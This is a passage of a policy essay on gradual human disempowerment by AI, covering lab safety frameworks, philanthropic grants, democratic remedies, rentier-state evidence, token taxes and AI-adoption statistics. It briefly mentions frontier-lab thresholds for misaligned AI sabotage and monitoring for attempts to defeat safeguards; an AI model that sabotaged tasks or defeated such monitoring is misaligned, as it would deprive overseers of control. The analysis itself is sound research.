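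The criteria of April 2025 therefore appear to stand, and the new work concentrates even more on how individual models behave. Staffing reflects the same priorities. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied breaking up its Preparedness team. A spokesperson pointed to research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement, who all report to the head of safety. The article, citing the *Financial Times*, also lists the company's ethics chief and chief futurist among recent departures. People in those posts might have taken an interest in slow social change, though nothing indicates that it was part of their job.

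### Anthropic's broader definition and narrower list

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has the more promising definition of "catastrophic risk". Version 3 took effect in February 2026, and the July revision uses the term for the gravest harms that advanced AI could cause, including threats to human existence and "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic deliberately uses the term in its plain meaning and handles statutory definitions, such as California's, in separate documents. A world in which people had permanently lost their influence over the economy and the state would surely count.

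But the staff work from a table of four thresholds:

- models that help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon;
- models that can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones;
- misaligned systems in high-stakes settings;
- systems that automate research in fields where rapid progress could upset international security.

Two of these touch on delegation. The misalignment threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, and Anthropic expects that it may one day cover systems inside governments. But it addresses sabotage, so a ministry that could not function without a perfectly loyal AI system would raise no concern under it. Anthropic will consider the research threshold met if its models could fully replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. As at OpenAI, the purpose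 is to detect runaway progress in AI, and nobody applies this test to any other workforce.

Anthropic revised the policy repeatedly during 2026. The changes that Anthropic (2026) lists for versions 3.1 to 3.3 concern the weapons thresholds, the definition of faster AI research and the rules for outside review. Its reports follow the policy's categories. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risk from particular models one threat at a time. Every such report must state the criteria by which Anthropic chose the risks to assess, which gives outsiders at least a basis for asking why gradual disempowerment is missing.

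The policy also describes the trap that Hammer Co. was in more clearly than the other two companies do. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever its rivals did. Version 3 drops this commitment, on the grounds that the overall risk depends on many developers, and that if one paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

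The policy also allows for "marginal risk analysis", in which Anthropic argues that its systems add relatively little to the dangers other companies' systems already pose. If this argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, must both approve the report. That is a sensible check on an occasional excuse when the risk comes from weapons, but the excuse would be available every time for gradual disempowerment, because each company's contribution is always small next to the total.

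### Why a model can pass every test and still add to the problem

Suppose ten companies each sell two models to banks, and each model handles 4% of a country's loan decisions, so that together they handle 80%. The safety team at each company tests its two models for weapons knowledge, hacking ability and deception, and finds nothing alarming. If one company withdrew its models, its banks would switch to the other nine, and the total would stay at 80%. Each company can also see only its own 8%, so none of them knows the total.

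The newest safeguards have the same mismatch. OpenAI's expanded monitoring looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, and the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. When a personnel department uses a model to reject applicants, it has authorised everything the model does, so no alert should go off. The effect on people's influence over who gets a job may take ten years to appear.

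Good safety work may even speed up delegation. If a bank finds that a model is more honest and makes fewer errors than its loan officers, it has a good reason to replace them. Making models reliable is still worthwhile, because an unreliable model in the same job would be worse. But a safety team can succeed completely at its own task while human influence shrinks.

Companies are willing to delay models for the reasons their frameworks recognise. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026. Anthropic later postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January to improve its alignment standards and better protect its model weights, the files that contain a trained model, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Neither company gave social effects as a reason.

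EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing a broader framework on the speed of AI research, separate from its safeguards for individual models. Slower research would give schools, unions and parliaments more time to adjust, so the framework could matter more for disempowerment than any existing threshold. But banks and ministries could keep adopting the models already on sale while research slowed.

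### The teams that study society

Anthropic's policy leaves "other concerns" to its usage policy and its societal impacts research. The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues is an example of such research. Anthropic also publishes the Economic Index, a series of reports on the kinds of work people use Claude for, and OpenAI's economists have published research on how people use ChatGPT. These teams have data that no labour ministry or statistics office can match.

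Their work has no formal place in the decision to release a model. At Anthropic, experts on each risk draft the report and collect comments, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision. The officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. The policy has no threshold for delegation, so the only concerns that a contract to automate a country's benefits office could raise under it are about weapons, sabotage or research. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the result.

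An economist at either company who expected a new model to displace human judgement on a large scale could publish a paper or try to persuade colleagues. This may have some influence, which is hard to judge from outside, but neither company's framework obliges anyone to respond. On the five tests of ownership, these teams do better than any regulator on information and fairly well on staff, but they have no power to act, and nobody they report to has a duty to respond.

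### Is it a company's place to decide?

The best defence of the companies is that they should not decide how much a society delegates to AI. Suppose Anthropic concluded that a country had handed over enough of its lending to AI and refused to serve any more of its banks. A private firm that nobody in that country elected would be overruling lawful choices by banks and their customers, which ought to alarm people who worry about losing influence over their economy. The refusal would also achieve little, because the banks could buy from a competitor. Shah and colleagues' point about new institutions leads to the same conclusion.

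The companies weaken this defence a little because they already restrict delegation in places. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that, from November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy requires high-risk uses in health, law and finance to involve a person with the authority to review and change Claude's recommendations. The rule covers one use at a time, and a reviewer who approves every recommendation may still comply with it. OpenAI's rules for model behaviour include a related aim. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that "human agency" is now one of five core values, meaning that models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. OpenAI concedes that current models do not yet fully live up to these values. Even if they did, the user in a hiring department is the employer, so giving users more agency would not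 help rejected applicants.

Critics can also point to the companies' financial interest in delegation. ETV Bharat, again drawing on the *Financial Times*, puts OpenAI's annual revenue at about $40 billion in August 2026, up from $24 billion at the end of 2025, and Anthropic's at $47 billion in May, up from $9 billion. Not all of this comes from work that people used to do, but the companies earn more as customers delegate more. This makes them poor judges of how much delegation is too much. They are also a poor choice as the only holders of the evidence, since they decide which figures to publish and when.

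Companies have a strong case for refusing to cap delegation, but a weak one for refusing to help measure it. A company needs no democratic mandate to count how many loan decisions, job applications and official letters pass through its models, and it can do so without losing customers to a rival. Anthropic could add delegation to its industry-wide recommendations, which are meant for things one company cannot achieve alone. Companies could fairly object that publishing detailed counts might reveal their customers' business and show competitors which markets are profitable. Those objections would be much weaker if each company gave its figures in confidence to a public body that published only the total.

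## Why have funders put little money into it?

A public body to add up the AI companies' figures would need funding, as would research into which figures it should collect. Private foundations pay for much of the work on AI risk outside the companies, and governments have recently added grant programmes. A foundation needs no statute and has no competitors, so it could take on gradual disempowerment more easily than a regulator or a frontier developer. Yet the grants on public record for work close to the problem are small.

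### How funders compare problems

Many donors who work on AI risk compare problems by three factors. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, explains the method in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*. Scale is how much harm the problem could do. Neglectedness is how little money and effort it already gets. Solvability, which funders usually call tractability, is how much progress extra effort would bring. The charity multiplies the three, so a very low score on one can cancel high scores on the others.

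Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety and uses similar criteria. According to the *Coefficient Giving* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, the organisation defines tractability as the likelihood that "a philanthropic funder can contribute to significant progress". It also aims to equalise marginal returns by moving money between causes until the last dollar does about as much good in each.

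Suppose a foundation has $1 million and must choose between funding work on engineered pandemics and work on gradual disempowerment. It values solving 1% of the pandemic problem at 100 points and solving 1% of the disempowerment problem at 300. 80,000 Hours estimates that philanthropists give about $1 billion to pandemic prevention, so another million adds 0.1%. If disempowerment gets $10 million, the same million adds 10%. Suppose also that each 1% increase in funding solves 0.05% of the pandemic problem, because people in that field already know what they want to buy, such as protective equipment and wastewater testing.

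If money worked as well against disempowerment as against pandemics, the million would be worth 150 points on disempowerment and half a point on pandemics. But the foundation doubts that money would work against disempowerment at all. The table shows the results if it puts the chance that money would work at 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. All the figures are invented except the $1 billion.

| | Pandemics | Disempowerment, 1 in 100 | Disempowerment, 1 in 1,000 |
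|---|---|---|---|
| Value of solving 1% of the problem | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Increase in funding from $1 million | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |
| Share solved by each 1% of extra funding | 0.05% | 0.0005% | 0.00005% |
| Value of the $1 million | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.15 |

Disempowerment starts with a 300-fold advantage, which disappears if the odds are 1 in 1,000. If the odds are zero, no scale is large enough to help. The choice depends on whether the odds are nearer 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish the two. A foundation that follows the rule about marginal returns and believes the last column will give disempowerment nothing, rather than a compromise amount.

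### What 80,000 Hours makes of the problem

80,000 Hours labels its profile of gradual disempowerment "exploratory". The charity thinks the problem could be very important and wants more people to work on it, but is very unsure how likely the scenarios are and does not know which interventions would be best. It also gives four reasons why someone might not find the problem pressing.

One reason is that the problem may solve itself, because advanced AI will help people deal with it if they avoid AI's other dangers. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the managers in the hammer trade already knew they were automating too much, and better advice would not have helped them.

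Another reason is that AI systems that aren't scheming against people are unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, even if they cause some disempowerment. That matters a great deal to donors who care mainly about extinction, but less to those who care about democracy.

A reader might also think that losing influence would not be a catastrophe. The charity describes a version in which benevolent AI systems run society and people flourish. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss would be a catastrophe, so two funders could accept the same forecast and still disagree about how bad the outcome would be.

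The remaining reason is that there may be no good solutions, a doubt the charity 80,000 Hours seems to share. It writes in its guide to ranking problems that there are "no convincing proposals" to stop economic competition from pushing human interests aside. It advises people to do research, and suggests that historians, economists and political scientists may be as useful as machine learning specialists.

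A sceptical grant officer could also quote the paper that introduced the term. In it, Kulveit and colleagues emphasise that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, and that making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions would not be enough. Besides the measures of influence, they suggest rules that require human oversight, progressive taxes on AI revenue, AI delegates that represent people's interests, and research on keeping whole societies aligned with human values. But a foundation cannot levy a tax or pass a rule, and the last two ideas are research programmes with no obvious end point.

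80,000 Hours nevertheless thinks that the right person could do even more good by pioneering an issue like this one than by working on its top three problems: loss of control of AI, AI-enabled concentration of power, and engineered pandemics. It compares such issues with AI safety in 2015, when the AI researcher Andrew Ng likened fear of an AI takeover to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The advice is consistent with doubts about whether the problem is tractable, because having one person work on it takes few resources and could help settle the question.

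The charity discloses that Coefficient Giving is its largest funder. The charity's views are therefore a reasonable guide to how donors in this circle think, but they aren't independent evidence of whether those donors are right.

### The grants on record

The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises donors, chiefly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, on which grants to make. For its 2025 round, it recommended a total of $34.33 million, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a breakdown based on the websites of the 89 organisations recommended for grants, puts 86% of the money under AI and 7% under biological risk.

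None of the listed grants has gradual disempowerment as its stated purpose. The closest is $706,000 for the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS), which led the work on the original paper. The AI & Democracy Foundation was recommended for $195,000, Forethought Research for $103,000 and the Plurality Institute for $100,000. The four total about $1.1 million, or 3% of the round, compared with $2 million for the AI Futures Project alone.

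Even the 3% is only a rough estimate. All four grants are for general support, so the recipients decide how to spend them. Some of the other grantees may do relevant work. The money for ACS includes a $306,000 matching pledge, which depends on other donors giving too.

Each evaluator at the Survival and Flourishing Fund estimates how much good another dollar would do at each organisation, rather than scoring causes, and software combines the estimates. According to the fund's *S-Process Tracks*, evaluators work in a main track or in one of two smaller tracks, which the fund created in 2024 to focus on freedom and fairness. The three evaluators on the freedom track accounted for $689,000 of the ACS recommendation, and the six on the main track for $17,000. The fund cautions that evaluators crossed the boundaries between tracks, so the gap may not reflect a disagreement about freedom. Still,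 the largest of the four grants depended almost entirely on three people's judgement.

For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund added separate themed rounds, including one called "Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment". Making individuals more capable is a different aim from keeping institutions dependent on people, though the round's name sounds close to the subject.

The British government has a programme whose scope fits better. The AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* describes systemic safety as work on the broader societal risks of AI deployment, "beyond the capabilities of individual models". The programme began with £4 million and was due to grow to £8.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. More than 300 teams applied, and 20 won grants of up to £200,000 each, as the AI Security Institute's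 *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* reports.

Several winners study parts of the problem. A Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin team is working on AI in the public sector, Gina Neff's project at Queen Mary University of London concerns the workplace, and researchers at Ulster University are examining AI agents in judicial decisions. No project title mentions the loss of human influence as a whole. The call for proposals may have discouraged such a project. The AI Safety Institute promised in *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* to prioritise "concrete, actionable approaches", which an applicant without a plausible plan would struggle to offer.

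The same institute has put much more money into aligning individual models. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports an average of £450,000 per team, awarded from over 800 applications. Two other large funders, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), support this programme, according to My Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*. The programme is about misaligned AI systems, so it may not pay for research on a bank whose models all work as intended.

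These lists leave out a great deal. Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios* reports that the organisation has formally investigated over 5,000 grants since 2012 and helped to direct more than $4 billion, across causes as different as farm animal welfare and global health. Any of its grants for AI policy or economics might support relevant research without using the term, as might grants from ARIA and Schmidt Sciences. 80,000 Hours names Coefficient Giving among the places where people could do relevant research. The absence of the term therefore doesn't show how much these three funders have spent on such research. The evidence for "little money" is the two published lists and 80,000 Hours' estimate that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, while many other AI risks have only tens.

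### Does a vague mechanism put donors off?

A donor might also hold back because the scenarios of gradual disempowerment are unclear. In an August 2026 critique, Jedlička lists social mechanisms that these scenarios leave out or barely develop. People interpret a new technology and then organise for or against it, as the Luddites did in 1811–12 and American screenwriters did in 2023 when they bargained over AI. Early choices become hard to reverse, and countries with different institutions develop differently. Jedlička thinks the European Union may absorb job losses better than the United States because it has stronger job protection and social security.

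His paper does not discuss funding, and it appeared too late to influence the 2025 grants. But the vagueness he describes was there from the start, so it could already have deterred donors.

Jedlička's argument affects the three factors differently. Likely resistance makes global, permanent disempowerment less probable, which lowers the expected scale. If unions and parties will resist anyway, a donor's money also adds less. But tractability rises, because a future with many possible branches has points where a grant could make a difference. Some branches are hard to reverse, which is a reason to act early. His example is the Gauge Act of 1846, in which Parliament set the width of Britain's railway tracks. A donor who accepted his whole argument might fund a comparison of how European and American workers bargain over AI, which is more concrete than most of the original paper's proposals.

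Doubts about the basic forecast are probably a greater obstacle. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, calls the economic argument "unconvincing as stated", while accepting that people would stop earning wages. Its author finds one version worth some consideration, in which AI systems are partly misaligned but do not seek power. Someone who reads the paper this way would lower their estimate of the problem's scale well before considering whether it is tractable.

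### What a small grant could do

The low tractability score applies to preventing disempowerment, not to measuring it. A team could count how many of a council's letters AI drafted last year without knowing how to stop the trend, and the result would be concrete enough for a programme like the AI Security Institute's. A foundation could reasonably object that figures are of little use unless somebody acts on them, and it cannot make a bank hand over its records. But it could pay for a first set of figures from organisations that volunteer, which would help a government judge whether it was worth compelling the rest.

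Tractability may also look low because so little has been tried. In the invented example, suppose a $1 million study could establish whether money works as well against disempowerment as against pandemics. If it does, the foundation moves its next $20 million, which would be worth 3,000 points. A 1 in 1,000 chance of that is worth 3 points, six times what the $1 million would achieve on pandemics. This estimate is generous, because it assumes that the study gives a clear answer and that the twentieth million does as much good as the first. But a donor who believes the worst column of the table could still have good reason to pay for the study.

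Other funders already support related work under different names. Examples include the grants on workplaces and judicial decisions, and Jedlička's paper, which the Czech education ministry funded through a general research programme. Labour economists and scholars of democracy draw on much larger budgets than AI safety does. Counting that money weakens both the claim that the problem is neglected and the case for new funding. If $1 billion rather than $10 million already goes to the problem, another million adds 0.1% instead of 10%, and the 300-fold advantage falls to threefold.

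It is debatable how much funding for research on AI's social effects should count as funding for work on gradual disempowerment. A labour economist may use one grant to count the clerks who lost their jobs to AI, while a political scientist uses another to study the ministry that automated its advice. Neither grant pays anyone to ask whether the clerks could still influence the ministry. Commissioning someone to combine such findings might cost no more than one of the AI Security Institute's £200,000 awards, and it would not require a plan for stopping disempowerment.

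## Do elections, markets and ordinary politics already deal with it?

Democracies have always relied on voters, customers, shareholders, unions and parliaments to preserve human influence, rather than on a dedicated ministry. These groups may already be responsible for the problem of gradual disempowerment, even though no statute assigns it to them. If they are, the gaps in AI law, company policy and philanthropy matter much less.

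Suppose a government hands decisions on disability benefits to AI, and rejected claimants can't find anyone to explain why. Newspapers print the worst cases, the opposition promises to bring back caseworkers, and the government loses the next election, all without anyone having to define or measure human influence. Markets can work similarly. Customers who want to discuss a loan with a person can move to a bank that employs loan officers, and a pension fund with shares in the old bank can vote against its directors.

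Unions have already won limits on AI. The American screenwriters' strike of 2023 lasted 148 days and ended with a contract that bars studios from requiring writers to use AI and from counting AI as a writer. Parliaments can go further by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money. Unlike a panel of experts, they also have the authority to decide how much a country should delegate to AI.

A parliament that has done nothing yet may be waiting to hear from voters. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told Robert Wiblin that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", with the government responding to the public's impulses.

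### Signs that politics is responding

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% in 2021, and about six in ten wanted more control over how it is used in their own lives. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year limit on state AI laws.

Some bills have dealt with delegation directly. California's legislature passed SB 7 in 2025 to stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, but Governor Newsom vetoed it that October. The next month, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill to make large companies and federal agencies report job losses from AI to the Labor Department. The department would then be monitoring one part of the problem.

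Larger job losses would probably bring a stronger response. The Dispatch's *Not Letting AI Master Us* predicts that a long disruption would replace right-wing populism with left-wing populism, as graduates who had lost even their driving jobs to AI turned against the party most enthusiastic about the technology. But that is a response to unemployment, and a comfortable citizen whose preferences no longer affect much has less to complain about at an election. In Yascha Mounk's *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us*, Mounk and Williams, a philosopher, discuss the related point that the current political fights over AI are not the important ones.

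### Does slow change give institutions time?

Elections come every few years and tax reforms take longer, so the case for ordinary politics is much stronger if AI also spreads slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it will. They call AI "normal" to reject the picture of it as a separate species that acts on its own. They don't mean that it is trivial, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

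They distinguish inventing a method from using it in products, and both from its spread through society. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank give the example of language models, then code editors built from them, then people who make simple apps with those editors. The later steps take time because, even if a model reads scans as well as a radiologist, a hospital still has to test it on its own patients, settle who is liable for mistakes, and reorganise the department. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan expects such effects to take "decades, not months or years". He adds that people have a great deal of collective agency over how AI changes professions, the economy and democracy.

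The labour market gives Narayanan some support. Ball expects far more from AI than Narayanan does, but he said in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) that anyone who expected machines to displace people, if told five or ten years ago what AI could do now, would probably have predicted far more joblessness than there is.

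Gradual disempowerment is a forecast of slow change, so slow change doesn't refute it. A bank that takes 30 years to hand over its lending to AI has still handed it over. Slow diffusion gives voters time to act, but this helps only if they still have the power to act. The essay *ai is not normal technology* also rejects the step from "impacts arrive gradually" to "therefore AI is normal technology", because early effects could be gradual even if AI is unlike earlier technologies.

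The history of earlier technologies is only partly reassuring. In Britain from about 1790 to 1830, a period economic historians call "Engels' pause", output per worker rose quickly while real wages stagnated. Institutions did adapt, but two generations of weavers and factory workers suffered from the delay. Most of them couldn't vote, so there is good reason to expect a faster response now that workers can. But the factories of the 1830s needed workers, an advantage today's workers may lose if AI can replace them.

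In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe established institutions as an important source of stability that also needs "serious reforms". In November 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and a colleague announced STABL, a non-profit research organisation that will study what slows AI's effects on society. A legal review in Jotwell notes that the argument of Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay does not extend to laws on present harms, including the displacement of workers. Someone could accept all their claims about the speed of AI's effects and still want a body that watches for disempowerment.

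The economist Dani Rodrik also thinks that people remain in charge. Writing in Mint in 2026, he says that AI companies, the businesses that use AI, professions and governments make decisions about it every day, and that the worst mistake would be to cede too much to it. He compares AI to performance-enhancing drugs and recommends self-restraint. But clean athletes lose to doped ones, so sport set up an agency to write the rules and organise testing. Rodrik's analogy therefore supports making an institution responsible for gradual disempowerment.

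### Why the mechanisms might weaken

Elections, strikes and taxes may work only because governments and firms need people. Hollywood screenwriters won their contract in 2023 after a 148-day strike because the studios had nobody else to write the scripts. If AI could have written scripts that audiences liked as much, the strike would have saved the studios money on writers' pay.

Governments also need people. Tax offices, for example, rely on most people paying without resistance. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who traced more responsive government partly to this dependence. A state that wanted a motivated army had reason to extend political rights.

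Soldiers can also refuse orders. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament, where lawmakers got inside and voted it down within hours. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office the following April, credited this to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who were slow to carry out their orders. A president with autonomous drones would not have had to rely on soldiers who might hold back.

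The loss of tax revenue can be put in numbers. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, take a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of national output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks as the tax on it rises. If ε is 1, a government can raise at most 37.5% of output by taxing work when capital takes 40% of income, but only about 9% when capital takes 90%. The government then has to raise money elsewhere, and whoever supplies it gets the attention that workers used to get.

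Pensioners are the best evidence that votes can protect people who have no economic leverage. Employers and armies don't need them, and most receive more from the state than they pay in. Yet since 2011 British governments have usually raised the state pension each year by the highest of wage growth, inflation or 2.5%, largely because pensioners vote. However, pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and those workers support generous pensions because they expect to draw one. If everyone were in the pensioners' position, people would have only their votes to protect them, and nobody has tested whether that would be enough.

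The premise that states will stop needing people is also open to doubt. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, officials will keep some power to object, and states' need for people will still give elections some support.

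### Redistribution and the shifted burden

Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution, the obvious political remedy for lost wages, can move the problem from the economy to the state. They call this shifting the burden.

Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year and pays $15,000 of it in income tax. If she emigrates because the government treats her badly, it loses $15,000 a year. Then AI takes her job, and the government pays her a basic income of $30,000 a year from taxes on AI companies. If she emigrates now, the government saves $30,000 a year, leaving aside the sales tax on what she buys. She is no poorer than many workers, but she has gone from a source of revenue to an expense. The government can also threaten to cut her basic income, and she no longer pays any income tax that she could withhold in response.

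A citizen can still vote against a government that cuts her income. But elections now have to protect that income as well as her political rights, when the government has less to lose by ignoring her.

Kulveit and colleagues find the same pattern elsewhere. If the state protects people from harmful AI-made culture, it gains power over what they read and how they understand the world. Giving voters more direct power over the state makes it more exposed to AI's influence on culture. These risks don't make redistribution a mistake, since without it the worker in the example would have no income.

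Some people would prefer to act before wages disappear. In The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?*, the moderator summarises an argument by Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, that a basic income comes after the damage and that "pre-distribution" would be better. One version might give every citizen shares in AI companies. Shareholders would be in a stronger position than people on benefits because their income wouldn't depend on an annual budget vote, although a hostile government could still tax or confiscate the shares.

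### What oil states show

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether oil money really weakens democracy in rentier states, the parallel that Kulveit and colleagues rely on.

Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) tested whether a state's oil exports, as a share of its economy, predicted how democratic it was five years later. Ross used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and scored each government from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic. He allowed for income, the earlier score, the Muslim share of the population, and membership of the OECD, the club of mostly rich democracies. More oil went with less democracy, and not only in the Middle East. A state as reliant on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 scored about 1.5 points lower than it otherwise would have. Ross found some support for three explanations: oil governments tax lightly and spend freely,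 they can afford stronger security forces, and their people are slower to move into work that helps them organise.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that comparing countries with one another can make a difference that existed before oil look like an effect of oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, became a kingdom in 1932 and found oil in commercial quantities in 1938, so oil did not make it a monarchy. Haber and Menaldo followed 168 countries over time, with data from as early as 1800 to 2006, including the years before each country relied on resources. They also compared producers with neighbours that had few resources. Countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals, and in many of the tests they became more democratic.

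Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), using Haber and Menaldo's own data. They argued that analysing two centuries together hides a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments then nationalised the industry and took the profit themselves. Andersen and Ross found that oil wealth made dictatorships less likely to become democracies only after that change.

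This evidence supports a narrower claim than Kulveit and colleagues need. Oil seems to help dictators stay in power, but the case that it brings down established democracies is weaker. People in stable democracies can take only limited comfort from that, because oil never replaced clerks, police or soldiers, and AI might.

The Gulf monarchies resemble the comfortable version of disempowerment. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents and do most of the work, while citizens have generous public jobs and services but little say over who governs. Irwin, Wu and Barez wrongly include Saudi Arabia and Oman among states where most citizens live in "abject poverty". Their example would be better without that claim, since a state can treat its citizens well without giving them much influence.

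### A tax on tokens

AI models read and write text in small chunks called tokens, and companies usually charge by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez want researchers to prioritise work on a tax on these sales. The revenue would go to the customer's country, so countries without their own AI companies would also benefit.

The cloud companies that run the models would check the token counts. If they could not verify a count from outside, they would charge a standard amount based on typical use, an idea taken from how Norway taxes oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's internal workings. The researchers admit that the first two methods are unsolved problems, so a tax today would need the inspections. A company that ran its own copy of a freely available model could avoid the tax.

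Foreign governments might object too. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies. The researchers suggest that a group of countries acting together, such as the EU, would be harder to intimidate. To avoid discouraging innovation, they propose a revenue threshold and a gradual start.

The token tax would apply only to final consumption, so a chatbot sold by one business to another would be exempt. This is a normal way to design a sales tax, but Hammer Co. would pay no tax on the AI agents running its office. In the hammer trade, only a tax on each automated task stopped firms from automating too much. The token tax would raise money but leave the incentive to automate mostly in place.

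According to Andersen and Ross, oil became a political danger once governments nationalised the industry and collected the profits themselves. A successful tax on AI would put governments in a similar position. Irwin, Wu and Barez recognise part of this problem, and want governments to pass such taxes before they lose their reasons to care about citizens. Passing the tax early might help if the law also gave citizens a claim on the money that a later government would find hard to revoke. The proposal is a research agenda, and there is no bill based on it.

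### Would an owner be worse than the problem?

In his late 2026 essay *The Silent Consensus*, Ball accepts that competition could push owners to let AI run their companies. He thinks many in the AI industry privately regard the end of human primacy as inevitable, and he rejects that view. He argues that people built civilisation and have lives that can go well or badly, so they don't lose their standing because something cleverer has arrived. The essay gives his own opinion, not OpenAI's.

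Ball also points out that there is no "we" that controls the world. This makes it hard to put any institution in charge of the problem, because one strong enough to stop the process would need control that nobody has now. He told his Harvard audience that if autonomous AI companies start to beat human ones, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window". The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI* attacks him for the remedies he discussed there, which it describes as agreements between government and industry and limits on who may have information about AI. It argues that these would end in a government-run monopoly. The article is hostile and may describe his proposals unfairly, but the fear is reasonable.

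Making one institution responsible for preventing disempowerment would be most dangerous in culture. A government-appointed commission with the power to limit AI in publishing could, a month before an election, investigate an opposition party for using AI to translate its leaflets into the languages of immigrant voters. Even if the commissioners were honest and the rule were neutral, the party would lose its leaflets. Those voters would also lose influence, because they learned what the party stood for from the translations. Much delegation to AI increases people's influence in this way, so no official can tell from the amount of AI involved whether a person has lost influence or gained it.

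The companies with the most to lose would also try to control the commission. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to shape policy and public attitudes. And a minister who had appointed a commission could refer every awkward question to it.

A monitor would raise fewer of these problems. Many countries ask about religion in their censuses without licensing churches. But records can do harm even without licensing. Dutch population registers listed people's religion before the Second World War, and the German occupiers used them to find Jews. A monitor of culture could avoid creating such records by sampling published work and reporting only totals, without recording which writers had used AI.

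## What do existing data show about how much is handed to AI?

Anyone monitoring gradual disempowerment could start from the figures on AI that statistics offices, AI companies and university researchers already publish. These figures measure use, delegation or loss of influence, three things that people often confuse.

A bank uses AI when a loan officer asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter, but it delegates the lending decision when a model decides who gets a loan and the officer signs whatever it recommends. People lose influence when the wishes of borrowers, staff and voters stop making much difference to who gets credit. Every employee at a bank could use AI without the bank delegating any decisions. Even if the bank delegated all its lending, people could keep most of their influence as long as regulators could order changes to the model and customers could easily go elsewhere. People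 can also lack influence without AI, as did a borrower whom head office turned down by a rigid formula in 1990.

### How many firms use AI

The best-known figures on AI use come from a US Census Bureau survey of firms, updated every two weeks. The survey used to ask whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation. In November the bureau began asking about AI "in any business function", and 17.3% of firms said yes.

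The Census Bureau's new question is better. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* points out that a software company might not know how to answer the old question about goods and services, which also left out finance, sales and customer service. But most of the jump from 10% to 17.3% probably reflects the new wording, so a chart that joins the two series would exaggerate the growth in adoption.

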